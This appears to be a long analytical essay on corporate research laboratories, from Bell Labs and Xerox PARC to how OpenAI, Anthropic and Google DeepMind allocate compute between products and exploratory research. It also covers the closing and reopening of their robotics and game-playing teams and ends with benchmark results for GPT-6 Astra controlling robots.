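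They tested this idea on selected companies that took technology out of PARC. Xerox judged these companies' prospects by the standards of its copier business. The successful ones changed their plans and ended up with business models very different from Xerox's, while the failures searched much less for a workable model. Among the successes was 3Com, which Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, left in 1979 to found, and which sold network cards for other manufacturers' computers. Adobe's founders left in 1982 after Xerox kept their printing language to itself, and they licensed a new one to printer makers.

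Xerox at first took a hands-off approach to these companies, then handled each case separately, and later set up an internal venture fund. It kept the ventures that fitted its strategy and let the others go, which meant giving up most of the profit from them.

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom already knew which ventures had succeeded when they compared them, a weakness that is hard to avoid in business history. Almost any surviving start-up has also changed its plans at some point. Still, their account explains the printer, which doesn't fit the usual story. PARC's researchers had great freedom, and the narrowing happened mostly after the research was done, when managers chose which results to sell.

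That freedom depended on income from Xerox's copiers. In 1975 Xerox settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its copier patents, and Japanese companies later took much of the market for smaller machines. In 2002 Xerox made PARC a separate subsidiary to do research for outside clients as well as for Xerox, and in 2023 it donated PARC to SRI, a non-profit research institute.

### The wider retreat from science

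Bell Labs and PARC are famous partly because they were unusual. *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) covers a much larger group, using scientific papers and patents matched to large listed American companies from 1980 to 2006. Among companies doing R&D, the number of papers per company fell by about 20% per decade, which would add up to more than 40% over the whole period.

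They also estimated how much investors valued the research. If two companies are alike except that one has published more science, any difference in their market value gives a rough idea of what investors will pay for that science. The same comparison works for patents, and for the prices paid to acquire companies. The value placed on scientific research fell over the period, while the value placed on patents stayed about the same.

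Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi found that the decline appeared to be associated with foreign competition and with companies concentrating on fewer lines of business. They did not think greater secrecy explained it, and they did not find that science had become less useful to inventors. The link with fewer lines of business fits Nelson's argument that a company with many products can use more of what its researchers find.

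The same economists, with Suh, argued in their 2019 review that a new division of labour had replaced the corporate laboratory. Universities do the research and large companies do the development, while start-ups and university licensing offices carry ideas from one to the other. They worry that too much is lost in this transfer. University results usually need more work before a company can use them, and a single university group rarely has the range of specialists or the equipment that a large company can bring together.

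Economists disagree about why the change happened. The 2019 review attributes it to antitrust policy. For decades regulators made it hard for a large company to grow by buying other companies, so it had to invent its own products. When the rules loosened in the 1980s, buying a start-up became easier than running a laboratory. Rosenthal agrees and adds that investors' focus on quarterly results and managers' stock options made matters worse.

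Works in Progress argues nearly the opposite, that a company has less reason to make a discovery that could dominate a market if it expects the government to break it up or give away its patents. Both could be right, since one argument is about limits on takeovers and the other is about penalties for growing large. But neither explains why executives were already losing faith in research by the late 1960s. Knott and Vinokurova recount that DuPont's managers had hoped for another nylon and Kodak's for a new kind of photography, and neither had arrived.

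### Were the laboratories worth having?

Knott and Vinokurova doubt that corporate laboratories were declining when people first began to lament their loss. In a preliminary paper, they used industry directories from 1975 to 1997 to count laboratories that reported to a company's headquarters rather than to a division. The share of listed R&D companies with such a laboratory rose from about 15% in 1975 to 35% in 1995, then dipped slightly in 1997.

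They then tested whether having a laboratory made a company's R&D more productive, measured as the percentage by which revenue rises when the company spends 1% more on R&D. The average was about 0.11, so a company that raised its R&D budget by 10% could expect roughly 1.1% more revenue. After matching companies on size, age, R&D spending and patents, they found that having a laboratory lowered the figure by 0.004. The difference is too small to matter much, but it doesn't support the idea that laboratories were the source of future growth.

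Related work goes back to 1921 and reaches harsher conclusions. *The Impact of Industrial Research Labs on Firms' R&D Productivity*, a conference abstract, puts the loss at 4.3%. Another abstract, *The Report of Corporate Research Labs' Death Was an Exaggeration*, gives estimates from 4.7% to 11%. Both attribute the loss to laboratories paying too little attention to outside ideas.

However, counting laboratories shows little about the work done in them. DuPont kept its central laboratory until 2016, so a count would include it throughout the years when its scientists' output of papers fell by two-thirds. The National Science Board reported in 1992 that large companies were moving effort from central laboratories into divisions, where the work was less risky and closer to what customers wanted. A company could make that change and still have its laboratory listed in the directory.

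The productivity measure also counts only the company's own revenue. By that standard the Alto was a waste of money, even though it shaped almost every personal computer that followed. If laboratories mostly benefit people other than their owners, the result supports the old argument that companies will spend too little on them.

Others think start-ups and universities have done the work of the old corporate labs well enough. In 1971, companies in the Fortune 500 won 41% of the R&D 100 awards, an annual prize for new technology. By 2006 their share had fallen to 6%, and most of the rest went to government laboratories, university teams and companies founded by academics. Small biotechnology companies discovered about half of the drugs approved in the 2010s. Arora and colleagues give the COVID-19 vaccines as an example of the new system at its best. BioNTech, a young German company, worked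 with Pfizer, which had the means to test, make and distribute a vaccine.

Works in Progress, which reports the awards and drug figures, is still not convinced. It notes that American output per hour grew by 2.82% a year between 1920 and 1970 but only 1.62% a year from 1970 to 2014. The slowdown fits the timing of the laboratories' decline, but so much else changed after 1970 that this proves little. The awards are better evidence, but they mostly show who turns ideas into new products, not who would have funded basic research like Shannon's mathematics.

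### How AI labs differ

Frontier labs differ most clearly from Bell Labs and Xerox PARC in market power. No frontier lab has anything like the Bell System's 85% of telephone service, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly for the same customers. Google and Meta have a closer equivalent in their advertising businesses. The experience of AT&T and Xerox suggests that exploratory work at Google and Meta should last longer than at OpenAI, and should come under the most pressure when their main business looks threatened.

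Bell Labs had regulatory protection that no AI lab has. Telephone regulators let AT&T recover its research costs from customers. ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) explains that today's rules for large technology companies, such as the European Union's Digital Markets Act, mostly restrict how those companies treat other businesses. These rules do not guarantee the companies an income. The 1956 decree also kept AT&T out of the computer business, so its computer scientists had no product race to join. A frontier lab can sell almost anything its models can do, so its managers have many more profitable ways to use a good researcher.

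Frontier AI labs have more control over their results than Bell Labs or PARC had. After 1956, any American company could use Bell's existing patents for free, and PARC showed visitors its best work. A frontier lab can sell access to a model without sharing the model itself or the methods behind it.

A frontier AI lab has much less time than Xerox had before a rival product appears. For about ten years after Xerox introduced the Model 914, no other company sold a serious plain-paper copier. Anthropic released its first Claude model four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A company that expects a rival so soon will find it hard to wait ten years for a research result, even if it could keep all the profit.

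Research and products also compete more directly in an AI lab than they did at Bell Labs, because the same chips can run experiments or serve customers. AT&T could not have used a physicist's equipment to carry telephone calls, so it had nothing to gain in the short run by taking that equipment away.

Finally, the old laboratories shrank, while AI labs are spending more every year. OpenAI's operating loss in a single recent quarter was about four times AT&T's entire R&D budget for 1988. The comparison is rough, because the loss includes the cost of serving customers and a dollar bought nearly three times as much in 1988. Lucent cut basic research when it was running out of money, whereas a frontier lab that drops a research line today is usually growing. AT&T after the break-up is a closer match, since its R&D budget was rising while competition increased. Basic research continued in those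 years, but it received only about a tenth of the budget even at Bell Labs, the most celebrated corporate laboratory.

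## How does a product priority reach a researcher's compute budget?

An OpenAI researcher who wants to test an idea has to apply to senior executives for compute credits, which let a project use a certain amount of the company's chips. When a product becomes more important, the executives can approve fewer requests for other projects without closing a team or announcing a change of direction. Other large technology companies ration chips in a similar way. OpenAI is the best-documented case, mostly because so many of its current and former employees have talked to reporters.

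### Applying for compute credits

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, helps decide which ideas get compute. The Core Memory podcast episode *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) describes him ranking 300 internal projects in a lab of 500 people. That averages fewer than two people per project, so many projects must be small enough for one refused compute request to stop them.

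In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was moving resources from experimental work to the large language models behind ChatGPT. The article, which The Irish Times also ran as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, drew on accounts from ten current and former employees. Researchers who did not work on language models often had their requests for compute refused, or received too little to show whether an idea worked.

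Too little compute can be almost as bad as none. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers test it on increasingly large models before anyone will risk a full training run on it. A team with only enough compute for the small tests has no stronger case the next time it requests more.

The teams behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and DALL-E, its image generator, felt neglected because executives considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT. One person said that OpenAI had also wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year. Earlier, OpenAI had refused requests from its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It disbanded the team in 2024.

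Most of these people spoke anonymously, and some had already left OpenAI. Nobody gave figures for how many requests the company approved, and it may have refused plenty from language-model researchers too. But several people independently said that a request's chances of approval depended on its subject.

### The code red and the Tworek dispute

In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Google had just released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's model on independent tests, and Anthropic's Claude was getting better at writing code. ChatGPT had about 800 million users, and investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion.

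Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, left the company on 5 January 2026. He had joined in 2019 and worked on its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026) credits that technology with starting a new era for the field. When he left, Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without losing what it has already learned.

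People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders rejected his appeals for more compute and staff, and that this ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Tworek said publicly that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", and he later started his own company.

Pachocki objected on scientific grounds. According to people familiar with the dispute, he disagreed with Tworek's particular approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model design was more promising. A chief scientist's job includes turning down ideas he expects to fail. If he was right, Arrow's advice to drop less promising approaches as results come in would also support his position.

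The dispute is therefore weaker evidence of commercial pressure than its timing suggests. Pachocki might have refused the same request at a lab with nothing to sell. But the approach he preferred was also the one that earned OpenAI's money, so his scientific judgement and the company's commercial interest supported the same decision. The evidence would be clearer if the chief scientist had wanted to fund the idea and the chips had still gone to ChatGPT, but nobody has described the Tworek dispute that way.

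### Where the compute goes

Chen rejected the employees' account. He told the Financial Times that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment". He also mentioned hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves, on questions "beyond any single product".

The best public figures support the first part of his reply. The research group Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its spending on compute in 2024:

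| Use | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and other research and development | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Final training runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last three months of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was only one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research spending in 2024 at $2 billion and the total for training and research at $5 billion. The figure for serving users probably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

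Epoch AI estimated how much of the $5 billion went on final training runs, which produce the models a company releases. For GPT-4.5, the largest model of that period, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges, such as 65,000 chips for 120 days at $2, give a cost of about $370 million. GPT-4.5 would then account for most of the half billion dollars spent on final training runs. The remaining $4.5 billion paid for test runs, generating training data, models that OpenAI never released and some basic research.

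Final training runs also use a minority of research and development compute at two Chinese AI companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to its filing for a stock-market listing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of this went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

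Serving customers, then, does not use most of the chips at either company. This weakens the simplest commercial explanation, that paying users crowd out experiments. Product priorities seem to affect which experiments a lab runs more than how much it experiments.

Chen and the employees can therefore both be right, depending on what "long-term" includes. Suppose nine-tenths of OpenAI's $4.5 billion for experiments in 2024 went to general language models. That would be $4.05 billion, or 60% of its total compute spending, and Chen could fairly call much of it long-term research that served no single product. All other experiments, from video to robotics, would share $450 million, or less than 7% of the total. If OpenAI then moved half of that $450 million to language models, the other teams would have good reason to complain, and Chen's statement would still be true.

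The nine-tenths figure is invented, and OpenAI has not published the real one. But Chen's description of the company's long-term plan fits this reading. He said the research was heading toward "an automated researcher", an AI system that does research itself. Anthropic has a similar aim. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes using AI to improve AI as the company's core business plan, which Anthropic believes it must achieve to keep up with its rivals. Such work is ambitious and may take years, but it mostly builds on the models the labs sell.

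The growth of OpenAI's compute budget further complicates the comparison. Epoch AI reports that the company's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A research line whose share was cut in half over that year would have lost only about a tenth of its funding. If OpenAI's smaller teams did receive too little compute to test their ideas, either their shares fell by more than half or their experiments began to need more compute.

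Video research looks more central at MiniMax, which sells video, than at a company that sells a chatbot. Denain and Wu estimate that one video model, Hailuo 02, took about 40% of the compute for the final training runs of the models MiniMax released in 2025. The Hailuo products brought in about a third of the company's revenue. The estimate for the model is very uncertain, ranging from $5 million to $51 million, and they consider it plausible partly because companies tend to spend more on training the models that earn more.

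### What 1,000 chips could earn

Suppose a researcher asks for 1,000 chips for 90 days. Running them day and night would use 1,000 × 90 × 24 = 2.16 million chip-hours. Epoch AI puts the typical rental price of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, at $2 an hour, so the experiment would cost $4.32 million. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assumed in March 2026, it would cost between $3.2 million and $6.5 million.

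An executive may weigh a researcher's request for compute against what the company could earn by using the same chips to serve customers. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about $3.7 billion, or $2.06 for each dollar it spent on serving users. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. If less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill went to serving customers, it earned at least $5.46 for each of those dollars.

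| Measure | Value of 2.16 million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Rental price at $2 an hour | $4.3 million |
| Revenue at OpenAI's 2024 rate | $8.9 million |
| Revenue at Anthropic's rate in the first half of 2026 | at least $23.6 million |

If the experiment has a 1 in 20 chance of success, a success would have to be worth about $86 million to the company to justify the rental price, or at least $470 million to justify giving up revenue at Anthropic's rate. A company that expected to keep only a quarter of the value, like the one with close rivals in the earlier two-project example, would need a discovery worth almost $1.9 billion to society to reach that $470 million.

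These figures overstate in some ways what a lab gives up by using chips for research. They count revenue rather than profit, and they are averages, so the next thousand chips might earn less. Extra chips add revenue only if customers want more than the company can already serve. The lab also had to use chips for research to develop the models that customers now pay for.

A lab that can rent more chips also doesn't have to choose between running the experiment and serving its customers. Anthropic paid $5.0 billion for compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and said this compute cost "significantly more" than its long-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Even if short-notice chips cost twice the usual price, the 90-day experiment would cost $8.6 million, far less than the revenue at Anthropic's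 rate. The revenue figure applies only when a lab cannot get more chips at a reasonable price.

OpenAI could probably afford many experiments of this size. Giving each of Chen's 300 projects 1,000 chips for 90 days, once a year, would cost about $1.3 billion, or 14% of its projected research and development compute for 2025. The shortage alone therefore poorly explains refusing small requests. The executives must also have thought the next language-model experiment was a better use of the chips, for scientific reasons, commercial reasons or both. But even OpenAI could run only a few tests near the size of GPT-4.5, at $370 million each.

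The incentive to use compute to serve customers has grown as the products have improved. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculated that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Compute costs then rose to 58% of revenue in the third quarter, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

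### Side quests and the end of Sora

OpenAI also cut products that used too many chips. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, then its head of applications, told employees that the company would pause all "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business users, according to CNBC reporting cited in Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. The Wall Street Journal also attributed the phrase to Simo and reported her warning that side quests had distracted OpenAI and that Anthropic's growing popularity should be a "wake-up call", according to Rumage (2026) in *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'*.

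A week later OpenAI announced it would close the Sora video app. The app had launched in September 2025 and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The closure ended that deal before any money changed hands.

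One person told The Wall Street Journal that Sora was losing $1 million a day. If all of that money went to renting chips at $2 an hour each, it would pay for about 21,000 running continuously, enough for 21 of the 1,000-chip experiments at once. But when OpenAI's executives closed Sora, they wanted the compute for the company's next general-purpose model and for business products, not for exploratory work.

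According to besthub.dev's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?*, Brockman said in an interview after the closure that OpenAI's priority list had only two items: a personal assistant and an AI agent that could solve difficult problems for its users. OpenAI did not have enough compute to support both fully, so a project outside the list had little chance of getting much.

The projects that survived suggest that chips mattered more than focus. OpenAI kept its plan to build consumer devices with the designer Jony Ive, and in April 2026 it bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show. Neither had much to do with selling coding tools to businesses, but a talk show needs hardly any AI chips, and a device still in development needs far fewer than a video app with hundreds of thousands of users.

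OpenAI had other reasons to close Sora. The app was losing popularity, and experts on faked videos and the estates of dead celebrities had complained about it. Axios noted that closing it also removed a source of copyright and safety trouble before a stock-market listing.

Sora's closure is also better evidence about OpenAI's products than about its research. OpenAI shut down the app but said the research team would keep working on world simulation, meaning models that predict how objects move and interact, to advance robotics. Moving researchers from a failing app to a harder problem could have made their work more exploratory. It would also have made them more dependent on compute credits, since they no longer had a product to justify their requests.

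### Stock-market listings

OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed for its listing in October 2026, and Parekh expected OpenAI's to follow in 2027. A listed company must report its finances every quarter, so investors can see a fall in profit long before they see the result of a five-year research project.

Anthropic experienced some of this when it added its third-quarter results to the filing. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, bringing revenue to $17 billion, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026) covered the results in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, just before the company was due to sell shares.

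Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. About $448 billion of this falls due before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Most of its customers pay for what they use, and many have no long-term contract, so its revenue could fall while its bills stayed the same. The company told investors that it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet these obligations. A manager in that position has good reason to prefer research that will bring in money before the payments are due.

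OpenAI's position is more difficult. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, puts its revenue in August at an annual rate of over $40 billion, or a little more than $10 billion a quarter. Its latest quarterly operating loss was about as large, at a reported $10.9 billion, so customers covered only about half of its costs. The company has to persuade investors to cover the rest, and an improvement in ChatGPT is easier to show them than progress on continual learning.

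OpenAI has also changed its leadership before its expected listing. In the summer of 2026, the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and Simo all left within about a month. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* describes Brockman, who had focused on compute and models the year before, as meeting more customers than ever.

A listing could also help exploratory research by bringing in money. Anthropic already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. One percent of that would pay for about 340 experiments, each using 1,000 chips for 90 days. Anthropic's legal form also gives managers some protection from shareholders. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, and that a trust with no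 financial stake will choose most of its directors. This might let Anthropic accept lower profits for the sake of research, but it does not reduce the compute bills.

Investors may not care much about research. Jenny Xiao, a former OpenAI researcher who now invests in start-ups, told the Financial Times that OpenAI's real advantage had become the habits of its hundreds of millions of users. If she is right, a better model matters mainly because it keeps those users from leaving, and research unrelated to ChatGPT adds little to the share price.

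### Model races and careers

Competition between models sets even shorter deadlines than long-term contracts do. A former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that companies want "the best model every quarter", and that this often means doing what they already know how to do. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old, which helps explain why companies want new models so often. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because some of its recent models disappointed customers.

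Under these conditions, a good researcher who spends a year on an uncertain idea misses at least two chances to improve a model that will earn most of the company's revenue. The race can affect the main models too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, and thinks OpenAI probably chose not to train GPT-5 for longer because of strong competition. A lab in too much of a hurry to train its most important model for longer is unlikely to wait years for a result in another field.

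Researchers can see which work the company rewards. One person familiar with OpenAI's research said that original work was "quite tough" there, and that life outside the central teams became "increasingly political". A former senior employee described being made to feel like a "second-class citizen to the main bets". An ambitious researcher can avoid this by moving to a language-model team, where compute is easier to get and the results are more likely to reach hundreds of millions of people. Each such move weakens the smaller projects and gives executives another reason to refuse those projects' next request.

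Others leave the company. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in 2025 after suggesting that the team was moving from impartial work toward promoting the company. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave, joined Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her departure said that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" job, protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Her work was closely connected to the product, but that evidently didn't guarantee support.

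The departures of senior people such as Tworek also affect compute budgets. A junior researcher with an unusual idea needs someone senior to argue for it when executives rank projects. If the people most interested in alternatives to language models keep leaving, executives will hear fewer arguments for funding those alternatives, and the next ranking can favour language models even more without new instructions from the top.

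## Why were the robotics and game-playing teams closed?

Jerry Tworek and Jakub Pachocki, who later disagreed about compute, both worked on projects that OpenAI dropped. Tworek helped build a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube. Pachocki led research on OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. OpenAI stopped both projects within about a year of those results. DeepMind stopped challenging professional video-game players at about the same time, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, closed a robotics business in 2023. OpenAI and Alphabet have since returned to robots and games, mostly by having general-purpose models control the robots and play the games.

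### What games and robots were for

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward that reflects how well it did, and adjusts itself to get a higher reward next time. This requires a clear reward and a huge number of attempts, and games provide both.

Robots were a harder test because trial and error on a real robot is slow and expensive. It is also unclear exactly what reward to give for folding a shirt, as *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #7* points out. OpenAI tried to avoid the slow, expensive trials by using simulation. It released Gym, a toolkit for reinforcement learning, in 2016 and a robot simulator called Roboschool in 2017. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's decade in robotics, explains that many copies of a simulated robot can practise at once without breaking anything.

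### OpenAI Five and the robot hand

In Dota 2, two teams of five fight for control of a map that each side can only partly see. A match lasts about 45 minutes, so the benefit of a decision may not appear until thousands of moves later. OpenAI Five learned by playing against current and older versions of itself, completing about 45,000 years of play in ten months. In April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. These matches used only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, so the program had not mastered the full game.

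The project was very large for its time. Training took about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day). GPT-3, which followed a year later, took about 3,640.

The robotics team used the same learning algorithm, PPO. In 2018 its robot hand, Dactyl, learned to turn a block to a chosen position, and in October 2019 it solved a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the neural network had to make the turns with one hand without dropping the cube.

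OpenAI trained the network entirely in simulation. Whenever it did well, the software widened the range of conditions it had to handle, such as the friction of the cube and the weight of its parts. OpenAI hoped that a network trained on so much variety could handle the real world as one more variation. This largely worked. The real hand kept going when researchers put a glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or prodded it with a toy giraffe.

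However, the network needed about 13,000 years of simulated practice to learn to handle one object. It solved 60% of the cubes that needed 15 turns, but only 20% of the hardest ones. A household robot would have to handle hundreds of objects, so this method looked like a slow way to build the one on OpenAI's 2016 list.

### From Atari to AlphaStar

DeepMind chose a series of games that each removed something its earlier programs had relied on. Its Atari program used one method for all 49 games and reached at least 75% of a human tester's score in 29 of them. The Atari games mostly reward quick reactions. Go requires planning and has far too many positions to search exhaustively, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one.

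AlphaGo had started by copying human players. In 2017 DeepMind trained a new version, AlphaGo Zero, purely through games against itself, and after three days it beat the version that had played Lee 100 games to none. DeepMind then used almost the same method in AlphaZero, which also learned chess and its Japanese relative, shogi.

StarCraft II added hidden information and real-time play. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned by imitating recorded human games, then trained for 44 days in a league of programs, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. By October 2019, it was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it needed human games to get started.

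### What became of game research

OpenAI retired OpenAI Five after the 2019 match, and DeepMind moved on from StarCraft later that year. OpenAI was then looking for investors, while Google funded DeepMind. The labs faced very different commercial pressures but made the same choice within months of each other, which suggests that the reason was mainly scientific. No general-purpose model had replaced these programs, but they had already beaten some of the best human players, so another victory would have taught researchers less.

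The contests therefore ended, but the labs kept using the methods behind them. OpenAI later used PPO to train language models on human ratings, an important step toward ChatGPT. In 2024 Google DeepMind combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method to make AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems.

Commercial pressure probably mattered more in January 2023, when DeepMind closed its office in Edmonton, Canada. Researchers there were known for work on reinforcement learning and poker. Alphabet was cutting 12,000 jobs that month, and no general model had made the Edmonton office's research unnecessary.

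Games have since returned at Google DeepMind in three forms:

- SIMA, introduced in 2024, follows spoken-style instructions such as "chop down a tree" in ordinary video games, using the same screen, keyboard and mouse controls as a person. The 2025 version runs on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and succeeds at about twice as many tasks as the original.
- Genie creates a playable world from a written description. The third version, from August 2025, can keep a world consistent for a few minutes, and Google DeepMind has used these worlds to test SIMA.
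- Game Arena, which Google launched in August 2025, makes general-purpose models play each other. OpenAI's o3 won the first chess tournament.

In all three, researchers use games to train or test general models, and winning matters only in Game Arena. The general-model teams have returned to the old problems, as the scientific explanation predicts. But the reason was not that general models had caught up with specialised programs, since the models in the 2025 chess tournament played far worse than free chess programs that run on a laptop. A game that a specialised program mastered years ago can still be a useful test for a model not built to play it.

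### Why OpenAI first left robotics

OpenAI wound down its first robotics team in 2020. According to Shao, Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who led the team, later said it closed because robot data was limited and other methods offered a more efficient path to artificial general intelligence. OpenAI could train a language model on text already online, but it had to produce all its robot data itself.

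General models had not made the team unnecessary, because none could yet control a robot. Even in April 2022, Google's SayCan system could use a language model only to plan. If asked to clean up a spill, the model might suggest finding a rag and going to the spill (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Other software still had to work out how to move the arm, which turned out to be harder.

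OpenAI probably closed the teams to move people and chips to the research that was advancing fastest, much as Arrow recommended. Revenue is a less obvious reason, since OpenAI had barely begun to sell anything and had Microsoft's 2019 investment. However, Zaremba explained the decision after GPT-3 had succeeded, when the choice looked more obvious than it could have when OpenAI made it.

OpenAI ended this line of research and needed it again four years later, when it could afford to collect the robot data it had lacked. In February 2025 it began building a laboratory in San Francisco for this purpose, which grew to about 100 staff working in three shifts, according to 凤凰网's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026). A lab with that much money in 2020 might have kept its roboticists, so in that limited sense a lack of money was part of the reason for the first closure too.

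### Google's robots

Everyday Robots, an Alphabet company that grew out of X, built wheeled robots with one arm to do chores in offices. It had more than 200 employees, and over 100 of its robots wiped tables and sorted rubbish at Google. Alphabet closed it in February 2023, a month after announcing the 12,000 job cuts, and moved some of the staff and technology to Google Research.

The commercial explanation fits this closure better than the scientific one. The robots were expensive and a long way from earning money, and Alphabet closed the company while cutting costs. General models could not yet do the job. But Alphabet mainly ended the attempt to build a business, and research on controlling robots continued.

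Google researchers had already used Everyday Robots machines for SayCan. Later in 2023, they took an existing model that could read text and images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model, a type of model that takes in a camera image and an instruction and outputs the numbers that move a robot's arm. Williams reports that the largest version ran on four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands per second.

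Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, introduced in 2025, continues this work. It combines a version of Gemini with a smaller model that controls the robot, and it needs training specifically for robotics, according to *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026). Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in 2026. Google has therefore made robotics part of its general-model work but still trains dedicated robot models.

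### OpenAI's second robotics team

OpenAI rebuilt its robotics team in 2024 and began a partnership with Figure, a start-up that makes humanoid robots. Figure ended the partnership in February 2025 to develop its own robot AI, and OpenAI expanded its own work. In March 2026, OpenAI leased a 200,000-square-foot site near San Francisco for robotics, according to 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026). Around June, Altman announced "OpenAI Robotics" and 19 job openings. Some reports say the team lasted only 166 days, counting from that announcement, but OpenAI had already been rebuilding it for about two years.

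In September OpenAI was still hiring heavily, with base salaries of up to $500,000. But by 13 November it had disbanded the separate team, and that week its booth at a robotics conference in Austin was empty. The researchers joined the main research group under Mark Chen, while the hardware and applied robotics staff joined Brockman's Applied organisation.

OpenAI said it was trying to speed up its work on robots. At the start of 2026, its researchers thought the best approach was to build on Sora, since a model that makes realistic video must have some understanding of how objects move. Then its general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, turned out to be able to control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI seemed to regard robotics as "no longer a special problem".

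### Can a general model run a robot?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The following week Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Its fifth attempt was surprisingly good.

To control a robot this way, the model receives a goal, camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. It outputs a small movement, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. Ordinary control software carries out the movement, and the model receives new images before choosing the next movement. Earlier language models had mostly given high-level instructions and left the movements to other software.

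Several groups soon compared Astra with systems trained specifically for robots. 宋 describes an Nvidia test that used a set of simulated tasks called RoboLab-120. The robot company Galbot ran a wider range of tests and published them in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026).

| Simulated test | GPT-6 Astra alone | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|
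| RoboLab-120 (宋) | 74.8% | 51% |
| Ten RoboLab tasks, mostly picking up and placing objects (Galbot Team) | 98% | 36% |
| Keeping a cylinder turning in a robot hand, share of steps on target (Galbot Team) | 0.5% | 76.9% |
| Moving and tilting a cylinder in a robot hand (Galbot Team) | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Astra's Nvidia score came from working through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. When Astra produced the robot's actions directly, it scored 66.3%, still well ahead of the specialised system.

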